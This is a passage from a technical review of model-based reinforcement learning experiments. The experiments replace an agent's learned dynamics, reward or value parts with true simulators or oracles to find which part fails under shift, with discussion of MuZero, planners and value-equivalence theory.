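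Swapping neural networks that pass latent states to each other has a more basic problem, because two training runs can encode the same situation in entirely different numbers. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, split trained driving agents into an encoder and a controller and recombined them. Even when both parts came from agents trained on the same task with the same green background, a plain swap scored only 175 on average. The score rose to 822 when a simple map, fitted on matched pairs of observations, translated one latent space into the other, so neither part had been faulty. On a lunar-landing task, the recombined agents scored well below intact ones even with the translation, perhaps because small mismatches there can cause a crash. Sasso, Sabatelli and Wiering (2022), in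 *Multi-Source Transfer Learning for Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the problem in Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3, by giving all agents the same fixed encoder before combining their parts.

Substituting a correct next state in a latent agent can also give the value estimate unfamiliar input. The experimenter gets that state by running the simulator, rendering an image and encoding it, but the value estimate may have trained mostly on imagined states. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports the converse for a learned planning cost, which had to be trained on imagined states because the planner scores those. For MuZero, it isn't clear what the correct latent state would be, because its model is only value-equivalent.

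A useful control is to swap the suspect part for an equally good one from another training run. Any return the agent then loses is due to a mismatch between the new part and the rest of the agent.

### Oracles that know too much

A simulator has information that a learned part may be unable to obtain. A camera image doesn't show how fast a block is sliding or exactly how it touches the gripper, but a simulator restored to the same moment has both. If a planner uses such a simulator as its transition model, the gain in performance comes from both better predictions and extra information about the current state.

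When outcomes are random, replacing the transition model with a copy of the simulator can make a correct model look faulty. Suppose an agent wins 1 point each time it correctly guesses the flip of a fair coin. With a perfect model of the coin, it averages 0.5 points per flip. With a copy of the simulator that includes its random number generator, it predicts every flip and averages 1. The experimenter would wrongly attribute the difference to an error in the transition model. A fair substitute draws fresh random outcomes and, where part of the state is hidden, samples from the states that fit what the agent has observed.

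The simulator may also be wrong. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* that their simulator sometimes returned a three-by-three mosaic of image fragments instead of the camera view, without raising an error. This happened often during planning but rarely in the standard benchmark, where the policy acts directly, so an ordinary benchmark run would probably not have exposed the fault.

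### Two correct values

A state's value depends on the policy the agent follows. Suppose an agent could collect 10 points behind the left door with the optimal policy, but would wander and collect only 2 with its current one. Behind the right door, it would collect 4 with either policy. An oracle for the current policy values the doors at 2 and 4, so the agent goes right. An oracle for the optimal policy values them at 10 and 4, so the agent goes left and, if the oracle also guides its later steps, collects all 10 points.

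Both oracles are correct, but the second supplies knowledge of how to act that the agent never had. With exact transitions and rewards and the optimal value $V^*$, looking one step ahead is enough to act optimally:

$$a = \arg\max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right] \right\}$$

An agent with exact optimal values for state-action pairs, $Q^*(s,a)$, needs neither a transition model nor a reward predictor. If the value oracle in the eight-way table used these optimal values, most of its 20-point gain could come from giving the robot the solution to the task.

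The value oracle should evaluate the same policy that the value estimate was trained to evaluate. In TD-MPC2 that is the policy prior, although the planner chooses the actions. After a shift, the correct value of a state depends on the new dynamics and rewards for the rest of the episode, so the oracle also brings in accurate information about both from beyond the planning horizon. The shorter the horizon, the more this inflates the apparent benefit of correcting the value estimate. Computing the oracle outside small grid worlds also requires running the policy many times in the simulator from every state the planner evaluates, and a CEM planner may score 9,000 candidates for a single plan.

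### Replacement at test time and in training

Replacing a faulty part after training doesn't undo what the other parts learned from it. DreamerV3's actor, for example, would keep the behavior it learned from a faulty reward predictor. A part may therefore still be at fault even if replacing it at test time doesn't improve performance.

The agent's prediction errors normally help train its encoder. In another experiment, Pandya blocked that signal and retrained the agent. Coverage fell by 44.3 percentage points with planning but showed no clear change when the policy acted on its own. Learning to predict had shaped a representation that the whole agent used, and inserting a simulator after training could not have revealed this.

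Retraining with a correct part removes the errors that the other parts learned from the faulty one. However, the agent then tries different actions, collects different data and trains its other parts on that data, so the gain cannot be attributed to the corrected part alone. Retraining also does not always help, since an offline agent can learn from the true dynamics and still end up with a collapsed value estimate.

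Transfer experiments test something different, because they carry some parts over to a new task and then continue training. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) let a variant of MuZero explore the survival game Crafter with only a novelty bonus as reward. They then reset some parts to random weights and trained the agent on the game's real tasks. The further training was necessary because an agent with a random part would have performed badly whichever part was reset. Performance dropped when they reset the transition model and dropped further when they also reset the policy prior. Resetting the heads that estimate reward and value for the current state made no visible difference.

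The reward and value heads had learned to predict the novelty bonus, which was of little use for the new tasks, so this result is not evidence that reward and value knowledge is unimportant. Walker and colleagues removed the parts in one fixed order, and the size of each drop depends on that order, as in the invented example. Sasso and colleagues found that copying the old reward and value networks in full slowed learning on a new task, while adding a fraction of the old weights to fresh random ones helped. Such results show which weights make a good starting point for further training, and weights can be a poor starting point even if their predictions were accurate before the shift.

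### Perfect dynamics and a planner that still fails

The fault may lie outside all three learned parts. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the transition model of LeWorldModel with the real simulator and kept the encoder, planning cost and search budget the same. The planner was CEM with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, scored by squared latent distance to a goal image. Each condition had 600 episodes per task. On Two-Room, success fell from 87.7 percent with the learned model to 85.5 percent with the true dynamics, a difference of 13 episodes that could be chance. On OGBench-Cube, success rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent.

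Nearly a quarter of the Cube episodes failed even with perfect predictions. Gao and colleagues checked the planner's candidates at two points in each episode. In 86 of the 87 failed Two-Room episodes and 127 of the 139 failed Cube episodes, no candidate at either point would have reached the goal. They conclude that the search was the bottleneck, and a second experiment supports this. When they returned to the learned model but started the search from a similar recorded demonstration, success was 98.2 percent on Two-Room and 88.3 percent on Cube, higher than with perfect predictions and no demonstration.

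They also prove that a finite search can fail even with a perfect model. Suppose at most a fraction $p$ of all possible plans succeed, their location is random, and each query reveals only whether the tested plan succeeds. After $n$ queries and one final choice, the chance of success is at most $(n+1)p$. With 9,000 queries and $p$ at one in a million, that is below 1 percent. This is a worst case, since the search can normally use the distance to the goal, which gives more information than success or failure alone.

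Gao and colleagues limit their claim to two tasks, one way of connecting the simulator, the original cost and the original search budget. In small tests, increasing the number of rounds from 30 to 60 barely helped the ordinary planner, but they did not vary the number of candidates per round. They left out Reacher because the ordinary planner already did about as well there as their method, and Push-T because the simulator failed as an oracle. In Push-T, leftover contact data corrupted the restored states, and a workaround changed the physics so much that the ordinary planner's success fell from 94 to 30 percent.

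The planning cost may also be at fault, because in CEM a misleading cost can drive good candidates out of the later rounds of the search. Gao and colleagues argue against this explanation because, when some candidates reached the goal, the cost ranked one of them first in 99.6 percent of cases on Two-Room and 95.6 percent on Cube. But in those cases about 93 to 95 percent of all candidates reached the goal, so on Cube a random pick would have done almost as well. Min and colleagues had also found this cost uninformative on Cube, even for true outcomes. And when Gao and colleagues kept the usual starting point but added a second learned score to the cost, success on Two-Room rose from 87.7 to 98.8 percent. The experiment rules out the transition model as the main cause of failure on these tasks, but it doesn't cleanly separate the search from the cost that guides it.

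*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct test, scoring a plan that is known to work with the planner's own cost. If the plan scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed it. If a failing candidate scores as well or better, the scoring is at fault. On PushT, the search was to blame in 29 of 34 failures with one model and 23 of 28 with another. On the robot-arm tasks of Metaworld, the known solution never scored better than the planner's candidates. The cost itself was sound there, since it told successes from failures with an accuracy of 0.94 when applied to images of real outcomes, compared with 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

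The faulty part also changed as the model got worse. When Jia and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of the PushT models without changing the task or the planner, most failures changed from search failures to scoring failures. Doubling the distance to the goal changed half of one model's failures in the same way. The faulty part could therefore be the planner under a mild shift and the transition model under a severe one.

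A planner can score candidate plans wrongly because it mispredicts their outcomes or because its objective misjudges those outcomes. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) separates the two causes by scoring the same candidates again with their true outcomes. If the planner's choice is then close to the best available, the prediction was at fault. Otherwise, the objective was. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* describes a clear case of a faulty objective. Beyond a certain distance from the goal, the distance between the agent's latent state and the goal's stopped growing and then shrank, so the planner could improve its score by moving away. Yet the agent's position could be recovered almost perfectly from the same latent states.

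Giving the planner more search does not test the planner alone, because more search can also exploit the model's errors. In *CriticJEPA* (2026), up to 90 steps of optimization on a maze task mainly improved the predicted score and had little effect on the executed result. Results also depend on how the search is organized. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares one long search with the same amount of search spread over several replans. On Push-T the single search solved 70 of 144 episodes and replanning solved 52, whereas on PointMaze replanning did better even with less search in total. In Pandya's agent, perfect dynamics gave 89.9 percent coverage when every search started from the policy's proposal, but only 49.4 percent when it started from the previous plan. How much a correct part improves performance therefore depends on the planner's settings, so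 an experimenter has to vary those settings along with the learned parts.

### The full experiment

No published study appears to substitute correct transitions, rewards and values in every combination across a graded series of shifts. Pandya's design comes closest, but both of its factors concern the transition model, and it doesn't include an environmental shift of increasing size. Walker and colleagues found that transfer worked less well on robot tasks with unfamiliar objects, but they examined the agent's components separately only on Crafter. Wibowo and colleagues use a grid world in which they can change one mechanism at a time, by making fixed obstacles move, shrinking the rewards for the target and the obstacles, or shifting the agent's field of view by one cell. They tested DQN, A2C and PPO, which learn without a transition model, and replaced no parts.

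Combining such a grid world with a model-based agent would fill the gap. Eight combinations of correct parts, five sizes of shift and three kinds of shift make 120 conditions. Adding a second, stronger planner doubles that to 240, and each condition needs several training runs. This is feasible in a grid world, where a table can hold the exact values, but much less feasible for a robot, where each correct value requires a fresh batch of simulated episodes.

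## What happens when a planner is given the true dynamics

Several studies have run part of the full experiment by giving a trained agent the true dynamics when it chose its actions and leaving its value estimate unchanged.

On familiar tasks, giving a planner the correct dynamics has usually improved performance by only a few percentage points. In changed mazes, agents with correct dynamics still did much worse than possible, because their values and policy priors came from other mazes. None of these studies also tested correct values, so neither finding shows that the value estimate fails first.

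### MuZero with a perfect simulator

In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero on eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified game called Minipacman, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board, and three control tasks with a double pendulum, a running cheetah and a standing humanoid. They then tested the trained agent on every task except Go, both with its learned model and with the real simulator, varying the number of simulations per move.

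Extra search with the learned model did not help overall. The agents normally used 10 to 50 simulations per move, and with 625, the median reward was 4.7 percentage points lower, possibly because model errors accumulated. With the simulator, reward rose with more search on every task except Hero, but the median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 percentage points at 25, 125 and 625 simulations.

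The simulator provided both correct next states and correct rewards, but fixing these two parts together gained little. However, the Sokoban agent already solved 96 percent of its puzzles, so perfect play could have added only 4 points. Search improved on acting directly from the policy prior by only 7.4 points, which also limits how much harm a bad model could do at decision time.

Ms. Pacman was the exception, since its score more than doubled at 625 simulations. However, MuZero sees only the last four frames, which do not show when the ghosts will stop being edible. The simulator has this information, which probably inflated the gain.

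### Correct dynamics with a different search

Hamrick and colleagues replaced the same agents' tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and chose the action with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed with any amount of search, whether the planner used the learned model or the simulator.

Sokoban is the clearest case. It has five actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one. With the simulator, the agent had the true reward and next state for every move and only had to pick the best. It still did much worse than when it followed its policy prior without search.

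The policy improvement theorem shows why the values must have been wrong. An agent with correct dynamics, correct rewards and exact optimal values can act optimally by looking one step ahead. If it has $V^\pi$, the exact values of its current policy $\pi$, the same lookahead gives a new policy $\pi'$ with $V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state. This is because the best action is at least as good as the average action under $\pi$, and choosing it at every step can't reduce the expected return. If MuZero's values had been exact, looking one step ahead would have matched or beaten its policy.

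The value errors could have been small. If a puzzle gives a reward only at the end and $\gamma = 0.99$, a move that wastes two steps lowers the true value by about 2 percent. Overestimating that move's value by 3 percent is enough to make it look best.

Hamrick and colleagues suggest that value estimates are least accurate after actions the policy rarely takes, because the agent has little experience of what follows. Tree search normally avoids these actions by following the policy prior, while breadth-first search tries them all. This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the collapse and did not measure value errors separately for common and rare actions. Their breadth-first search also passed the highest value it found back up the tree, where MuZero uses an average. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates favours overestimates even when the noise is the same for every action.

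Later work has found that MuZero's transition model is also inaccurate when used to evaluate unfamiliar policies, so both parts may fail on rare actions when the planner uses the learned model. For continuous control, *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that model error did not correlate with planning performance, and that adding search to the MR.Q agent increased value overestimation and lowered the agent's performance.

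### Choosing among six policies

A larger test on familiar tasks gave almost the same figure as the MuZero study. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, started with six trained policies for reaching goals. At each decision, their system (WMPA) runs every policy forward for 1 to 10 steps in a learned transition model. A single value estimate $V$ scores the imagined states, given the goal $g$, and each policy $i$ receives the highest score along its path:

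$$S_i = \max_{1 \le h \le k} V(\hat s_h^{\,i}, g)$$

The policy with the highest $S_i$ then acts for a few steps before the next comparison. Across 18 datasets of mazes, robot-arm tasks and button puzzles, this method had an average success rate of 58 percent, compared with 44 percent for the best single policy.

Replacing the learned model with the true simulator added another 2 points to success on average. The gain was statistically significant on only two datasets, both from a task called Scene, where it was 7 points. The simulator did not significantly reduce success on any dataset.

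A proof in the same paper helps explain why the gain was small. If the best policy would score $\Delta$ higher than a bad one under the true dynamics, and model errors change each score by less than $\Delta/2$, the bad policy can't overtake the best. With true scores of −10 and −14, for example, errors below 2 can't change the ranking. Six separately trained policies may well lead to clearly different states, so their scores can be far apart. CEM has to rank hundreds of similar action sequences, so much smaller errors could change its choice.

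The proof assumes that the value estimate would rank the policies well if the predictions were perfect, but this was not always true. On a point-maze dataset, success was 79 percent with the learned model and 80 percent with the simulator. A rule that switched to a random other policy whenever the agent stopped moving, without using a model or values, reached 94 to 99 percent. Quan and colleagues suggest that WMPA may keep choosing a policy that is stuck, which perfect one-step predictions evidently did not prevent.

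Changing the value estimate affected success much more than using the simulator did. The researchers had two designs for the value estimate, one based on distances in a latent space and one without that structure, and used whichever they expected to suit each family of tasks. Swapping the two lowered average success by about 20 points, and on one puzzle dataset success fell from 100 to 13 percent. This drop is not directly comparable to the 2-point change from the simulator, because the simulator replaced a part with a correct one, while the swap usually replaced a part with a worse one. How much WMPA would gain from correct values is unknown.

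Another experiment scored each policy's imagined future with that policy's own value estimate. It used only three of the policies, whose estimates were all trained to measure the same quantity. Average success was 4 points below that of the best of the three policies, whereas it was 11 points above with a shared value estimate. The system tended to choose the policy with the most optimistic estimates. In a maze for a four-legged robot, it kept choosing a policy that succeeds 19 percent of the time over one that succeeds 90 percent. Both kinds of scoring used the same transition model, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

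### True next states in a text game

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, ran a similar test on a language model playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the policy proposes four actions, a critic estimates the probability of eventual success from the state each action would lead to, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Over 274 games, they kept the policy and critic fixed and varied the source of the next state.

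| How the agent chose among its four candidate actions | Success |
|---|---|
| Majority vote, without the critic | 56.9% |
| Critic, next state predicted by an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic, next state predicted by a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, true next state | 70.4% |

Even with no training on the game, the base language model predicted next states that were useful to the critic. Training it as a world model added 4.7 points, and replacing its predictions with the true next states added another 4.0.

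Those last 4 points probably reflect access to the new list of possible actions rather than prediction error. A true next state includes that list, but the world model predicts only the observation and keeps the old list. Combining the true observation with the old list gave 65.3 percent success, about the same as the trained model. A better model could predict some changes to the list, but not all of them. Opening a cabinet may reveal objects that the agent has never seen, and the true next state includes them before the agent has decided to open it. Removing newly revealed objects from the true observation lowered success to 59.1 percent.

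Likewise, the model exactly predicted 99.7 percent of the observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26 percent of those that revealed new objects. Its predictions about new objects were still useful because they often indicated whether the object the agent needed was likely to be there.

The critic was poor at ranking actions in most comparisons. Gao, Zhang and colleagues took pairs of actions from the same state and played each action out three times. In 195 pairs the two actions had different success rates, and the critic ordered 57 percent of these pairs correctly, where chance is 50. This figure may understate the critic's accuracy, because three games give only a noisy estimate of an action's success rate. If two actions truly succeed 40 and 60 percent of the time, three games of each will put them in the wrong order in about a quarter of the cases where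 their numbers of successes differ, so even a perfect critic would score only about 75 percent on such pairs.

Such a critic could raise success by 13.5 points over majority vote because it was much more reliable when the choice was important. In 12 of the pairs, one action led to success all three times and the other never did, and the critic ordered 11 of these pairs correctly. It also scored 71 percent in the quarter of pairs where its two estimates differed most. An episode can last 40 steps, so the agent has many chances to benefit from a slightly better choice.

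The researchers repeated the test on nine other policies, taken from three training runs at three stages. For all nine, success was higher with true next states than with predicted ones, by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The world model had learned from an earlier, weaker policy and received no further training, while each policy used its own up-to-date critic. The gap was no larger for the latest policies than for the earlier ones, so the change in behaviour did not make the model's errors more harmful, although the rules of the game stayed the same throughout.

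### New mazes for MuZero

On familiar tasks, then, learned dynamics can be good enough that the true dynamics add little. This may not hold after a shift, because a learned model may become much worse while the simulator stays correct. Hamrick and colleagues tested this in Minipacman, where the agent collects food in a maze while avoiding ghosts.

The agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes made by a random generator. They were then tested on new mazes from the same generator and on a hand-made maze that resembled the one in Ms. Pacman and had its own rule for the number of ghosts. The rules of movement stayed the same, so the tests changed the starting states but not the dynamics.

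When agents planned with the learned model, extra search raised reward very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which reward fell sharply. Agents given the simulator did somewhat better, and extra search helped them most when they had trained on few mazes. This is evidence that correct dynamics and rewards can make up for part of a shift. But even with the simulator, performance levelled off far below that of agents trained directly on the test maze, and it began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

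The transition model can't be responsible for that final decline, because the planner was no longer using it. The likely cause is the way tree search treats unpromising actions. MuZero's search adds a bonus to the value of each action, and for an action that the search has not yet tried, the bonus is

$$c\, p\, \sqrt{N}$$

where $p$ is the action's probability under the policy prior, $N$ is the number of simulations so far and $c$ is about 1.25 at first and grows slowly. Take an action with a prior probability of 1 percent. Its bonus is about 0.04 after 10 simulations, the number used in training, 0.14 after 125 and 0.8 after 3,125, on a scale where estimated values run from 0 to 1. A very long search therefore examines actions that a short one would ignore. If the values after those actions are too high, the search may come to prefer them, as breadth-first search did.

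More simulations do not remove the need for good value estimates either. With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five moves, so even the largest search could not cover them all, and the planner depends on the value estimate for everything after those moves.

The relationship between the number of simulations and reward was similar on new mazes from the same generator and on the hand-made maze. With the learned model, the rank correlation was −0.54 on both. With the simulator, it was 0.25 on the new mazes and 0.33 on the hand-made one. The agents may therefore have done poorly because they had seen few mazes, not because the hand-made maze was of a different kind.

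The plateau shows that correcting the transition model and the reward predictor was not enough to recover all of the lost performance. We can't tell how much of the remaining loss was due to the value estimate, because it and the policy prior were both trained on the wrong mazes and neither was replaced. Hamrick and colleagues also conclude that search can't make up for values and policies that don't generalize, and that if they do, the agent may not need a model to generalize.

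### Outdated values in a changed maze

In Minipacman, the networks' input included the new maze. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, studied a harsher case, in which the value and policy networks take only the agent's coordinates as input. The agent crosses an 8×8 grid from one corner to the opposite one, through a gap in each of two walls. After training, the researchers moved the gaps and gave the planner the correct new map, but the networks' values and action probabilities for each position stayed exactly the same.

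When both gaps moved to the opposite side, standard AlphaZero search performed poorly, and running a relatively large number of simulations hardly helped. Ignoring the policy prior improved results under some of the milder changes but still left the agent far from optimal.

The search could not correct the old values quickly enough. Suppose the network assigns a high value to a square in front of a gap that is now closed. The planner correctly predicts that moving forward will leave the agent where it is, but bumping into the wall carries no penalty. Each bump therefore lowers the value only through discounting, which multiplies it by 0.95. It takes 14 bumps in a row to halve the value.

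Tamassia and Böhmer solved the problem without changing the networks. They made the search follow the highest values instead of exploring, kept the search tree from one move to the next, and stopped the search from returning to a square it had already visited on the same path. Together these changes gave near-optimal results on every test maze, even with few simulations. Blocking repeated squares was essential, since without it the return on the two reversed mazes was close to zero at every number of simulations they tried.

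This makes it hard to attribute the failure to one part. The value estimates were wrong, and correct ones would have led the agent to the goal, but a better planner also reached it using the wrong values. Because fixing the search recovered the return, the search was also a cause of the failure, as it was for the planners that failed on block-moving tasks despite perfect predictions. The fix may be harder to apply to larger problems, because it relies on a small, fully visible world without randomness, where returning to the same square is never useful.

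The experiment also does not show which part would have failed first in an agent that had learned all three. A transition model trained on the old maze would have predicted that the agent could walk through the closed gap, but the researchers prevented that error by supplying the correct map.

The result can be different when the planner's objective is still valid after the dynamics change. *JEPA-TTT* (2026) describes an agent that plans with CEM, using a latent transition model and a reward predictor trained before deployment. After the dynamics shift, only the transition model keeps learning, while the encoder and reward predictor stay frozen. In the examples shown, the original model predicted a higher return for a plan that did worse in the environment, and the updated model ranked the plans correctly. Nothing else in the planner had changed, so the wrong ranking came from the transition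 model. The updated model was still learned, so an agent could make this repair itself, whereas it could not give itself a perfect simulator.

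## When the transition model fails first

In the JEPA-TTT example, the dynamics changed and the transition model was the part that needed repair. A transition model can also fail while the environment stays the same, if the planner runs it on actions that the agent rarely tried in training. The best-studied case is MuZero, whose model never learns from observed next states.

### Value equivalence

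Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model has to get right. They start from the Bellman operator, which takes a policy $\pi$ and any function $v$ that assigns numbers to states, and looks one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Here $A$ is an action drawn from the policy and $S'$ is the next state. A learned model has its own rewards and transitions, and so its own operator $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Choose some policies, $\Pi$, and some functions, $\mathcal{V}$. For these, the model counts as value equivalent to the environment if

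$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The definition doesn't require the predicted next state to be the real one. Suppose an action takes a robot to the kitchen but its model predicts the garage. If both rooms have a value of 5, the two sides of the equation still match, and a loss built on the definition doesn't correct the error, because it only corrects errors that affect the values used in training. If the kitchen's value later rises to 9, the model undervalues the action by $4\gamma$, even though the real dynamics haven't changed.

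Adding policies and functions narrows the set of equivalent models, but slowly. With 100 states and 4 actions, the transition model has 39,600 free parameters. Ten independent value functions and four constant policies, one per action, impose 4,000 equations, which can leave about nine tenths of those parameters undetermined. The set shrinks to the true model alone only when the functions span every function of the state and the policies cover every action.

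A year later, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) relaxed the condition so that the model only has to give each policy in $\Pi$ its correct long-run value. If it does so for every deterministic policy, any policy optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. This holds even if the model assigns arbitrary dynamics to features that don't affect value, such as the background of an image.

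The guarantee can fail if one policy is missing from the set. If the missing policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it, and planning then returns a worse policy. Grimm and colleagues also show that a simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in this sense. But an agent has data only from policies it has already followed, and planning is meant to find a better one.

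### MuZero's model on unfamiliar actions

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly the accuracy of MuZero's model declines away from familiar behaviour. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of actions, they compared the sum of discounted rewards the model predicted with the sum from the real environment. This measure doesn't involve the value estimate, so any error comes from the transition model and the reward predictor together.

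When the agents chose the actions, the model's error was close to zero over short sequences and grew steadily with length. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. This pattern held in all three environments and seemed to strengthen with training, possibly because the agents' behaviour became less varied.

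They also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. This limits how far planning can improve an agent, because the model's evaluation of a better policy is unreliable. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because the test there covered only five steps.

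For the planning tests, they removed the value estimate because it might have compensated for a poor model. When the tree search reached a new state, it took random actions in the model from there and added up the predicted rewards. In half of the tests, they also replaced the policy prior with a uniform one, so the search no longer favoured familiar actions. They then ran the same searches with the true environment in place of the learned model.

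| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, trained policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far below the true model | Better than the prior alone, but gained much less than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the prior alone, but gained much less than with the true model |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the prior alone |

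In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, correcting the model recovered a lot of return, so the model had failed by the definition used here, although the test corrected transitions and rewards together. The test was also harsh, because random actions are unlike the agent's own behaviour and take the model to where it is least accurate. An ordinary MuZero agent depends on its model much less.

The reverse combination, true dynamics with MuZero's learned values, failed in Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search. So on unfamiliar actions, either the learned values or the learned dynamics can ruin a search without errors from the other. Neither study tested gradually less familiar actions while correcting each part in turn, so we can't tell which fails first.

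A trained policy prior normally hides both weaknesses by keeping the search among actions for which the model has data. In Cart Pole, after 2,000 training steps, He and colleagues found smaller errors along the search's imagined trajectories with the trained prior than with a uniform one. This effect probably helps explain why Hamrick and colleagues gained only about 2 percentage points from a perfect simulator on familiar tasks.

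The prior can also become a problem after a shift. In Tamassia and Böhmer's changed mazes, ignoring the prior sometimes improved results, but their planner had the correct new map. An agent with a learned model would have to choose between following an outdated prior and searching where its model is unreliable.

### Long imagined futures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained one agent for each of five games and added a decoder that turns the model's latent states back into boards or screen images. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded positions roughly followed the real game even when the model predicted the whole game from the first move. In Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, the decoded images stayed close to the real game for about five steps, the number the model is trained to predict. Errors were especially likely for small moving objects.

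The model also generally made larger errors on positions from the earliest training games that the final agent no longer reached. The rules had not changed, so the model had become less reliable on positions that its current policy avoids.

Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's good play to the averaging in its search, which lets errors in opposite directions partly cancel. In Go, averaging the values of 15 or 30 successive imagined states produced a much smaller error than using one state's value. Averaging made no difference in Pong, but the error there stayed within limits anyway. Averaging can't help if the model overrates every state along a branch.

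They also varied the number of simulations per move. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already reached the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations per move, compared with 18 in training. The decoder also had the most trouble with moving objects in these two games, losing the ball in Breakout and blurring the ghosts in Ms. Pacman.

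Guei and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors from the transition model caused the decline. That is plausible, but they did not repeat the large searches with the real game in place of the transition model. In Minipacman, Hamrick and colleagues found that their largest searches lowered performance even with the true dynamics, so the other learned parts alone can cause such a decline.

### A loss that favours too little randomness

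MuZero's training method has a further weakness when the transition model is stochastic, meaning that it assigns probabilities to several possible next states. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that losses like MuZero's can then be lowest for a wrong model, even with unlimited data. They call such losses uncalibrated.

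A small example shows why. An action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and there is also a third state worth 6. A correct model imagines the first two states half the time each. But training compares one imagined outcome with one real outcome, and the two disagree half the time, so the average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts the third state has an average squared error of only 26. That state never follows the action, and its value of 6 differs from the correct average of 5. In general,

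$$\text{expected loss} = \left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{world}}[V]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{model}}(V) + \mathrm{Var}_{\text{world}}(V)$$

The last term is the same for every model, but the middle term penalizes a model for predicting varied outcomes, even when real outcomes vary. The proposed correction draws several imagined outcomes, estimates their variance and subtracts it from the loss. In the example, the losses become 25 for the correct model and 26 for the wrong one.

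The correction is not enough if the same loss also trains the value estimate. Whenever the model imagines the state worth 10 and the real outcome is the state worth 0, training pulls the higher value down. Both values drift towards 5, even if the model is an exact copy of the environment. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the values with ordinary bootstrapping, which compares each state only with what follows it.

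Most agents of this type, including MuZero and TD-MPC2, avoid the problem because their transition models are deterministic, so it can't explain the failures that He and colleagues found. In experiments with stochastic models, the correction gave the lowest value error on small random problems, except where the environment was almost deterministic. On simulated robots, the correction clearly improved the MuZero-type loss for a humanoid but made little difference for a dog.

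### New levels and new tasks

A transition model that learns from observations has training targets that don't depend on the reward, so one might expect it to hold up better in new situations. Whether an error shows a flaw in the model depends on what is new. If the physics has changed, predictions based on the old data are wrong, and even an ideal learner needs new experience. If familiar things appear in a new combination, the data may contain everything needed to predict the outcome, and an error is then a failure to generalize. A fact may also be missing from both the data and the current observation, like the contents of a closed cabinet in ALFWorld, in which case even a perfect model can only assign probabilities.

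*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested new combinations with Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generates new levels automatically. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. The paper compared MuZero with a similar agent that has no model, and with versions of MuZero that also had to predict future images or latent states. The maximum possible score is 1.

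| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning, learns a model but doesn't plan | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also reconstructs future images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also identifies the correct future state among alternatives | 0.63 |
| MuZero, also predicts its own future latent states | 0.64 |

Learning from observations thus improved the score as much as switching from Q-learning to MuZero did. The benefit was small with 10 training levels and substantial with 100 or more. In the game Chaser, images decoded from ordinary MuZero's predictions five steps ahead lost the character's exact position, while those from the version trained on images kept it. Anand and colleagues conclude that in varied environments, reward alone may not be enough to learn even the dynamics relevant to the task.

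This is good evidence that MuZero's original training left its networks with too little information about the dynamics. It doesn't show that the transition model was the weakest part, because the extra losses also train the encoder, which every other part uses. In the second row of the table, learning a model raised the score by 0.09 without any planning, which shows how large such side effects can be.

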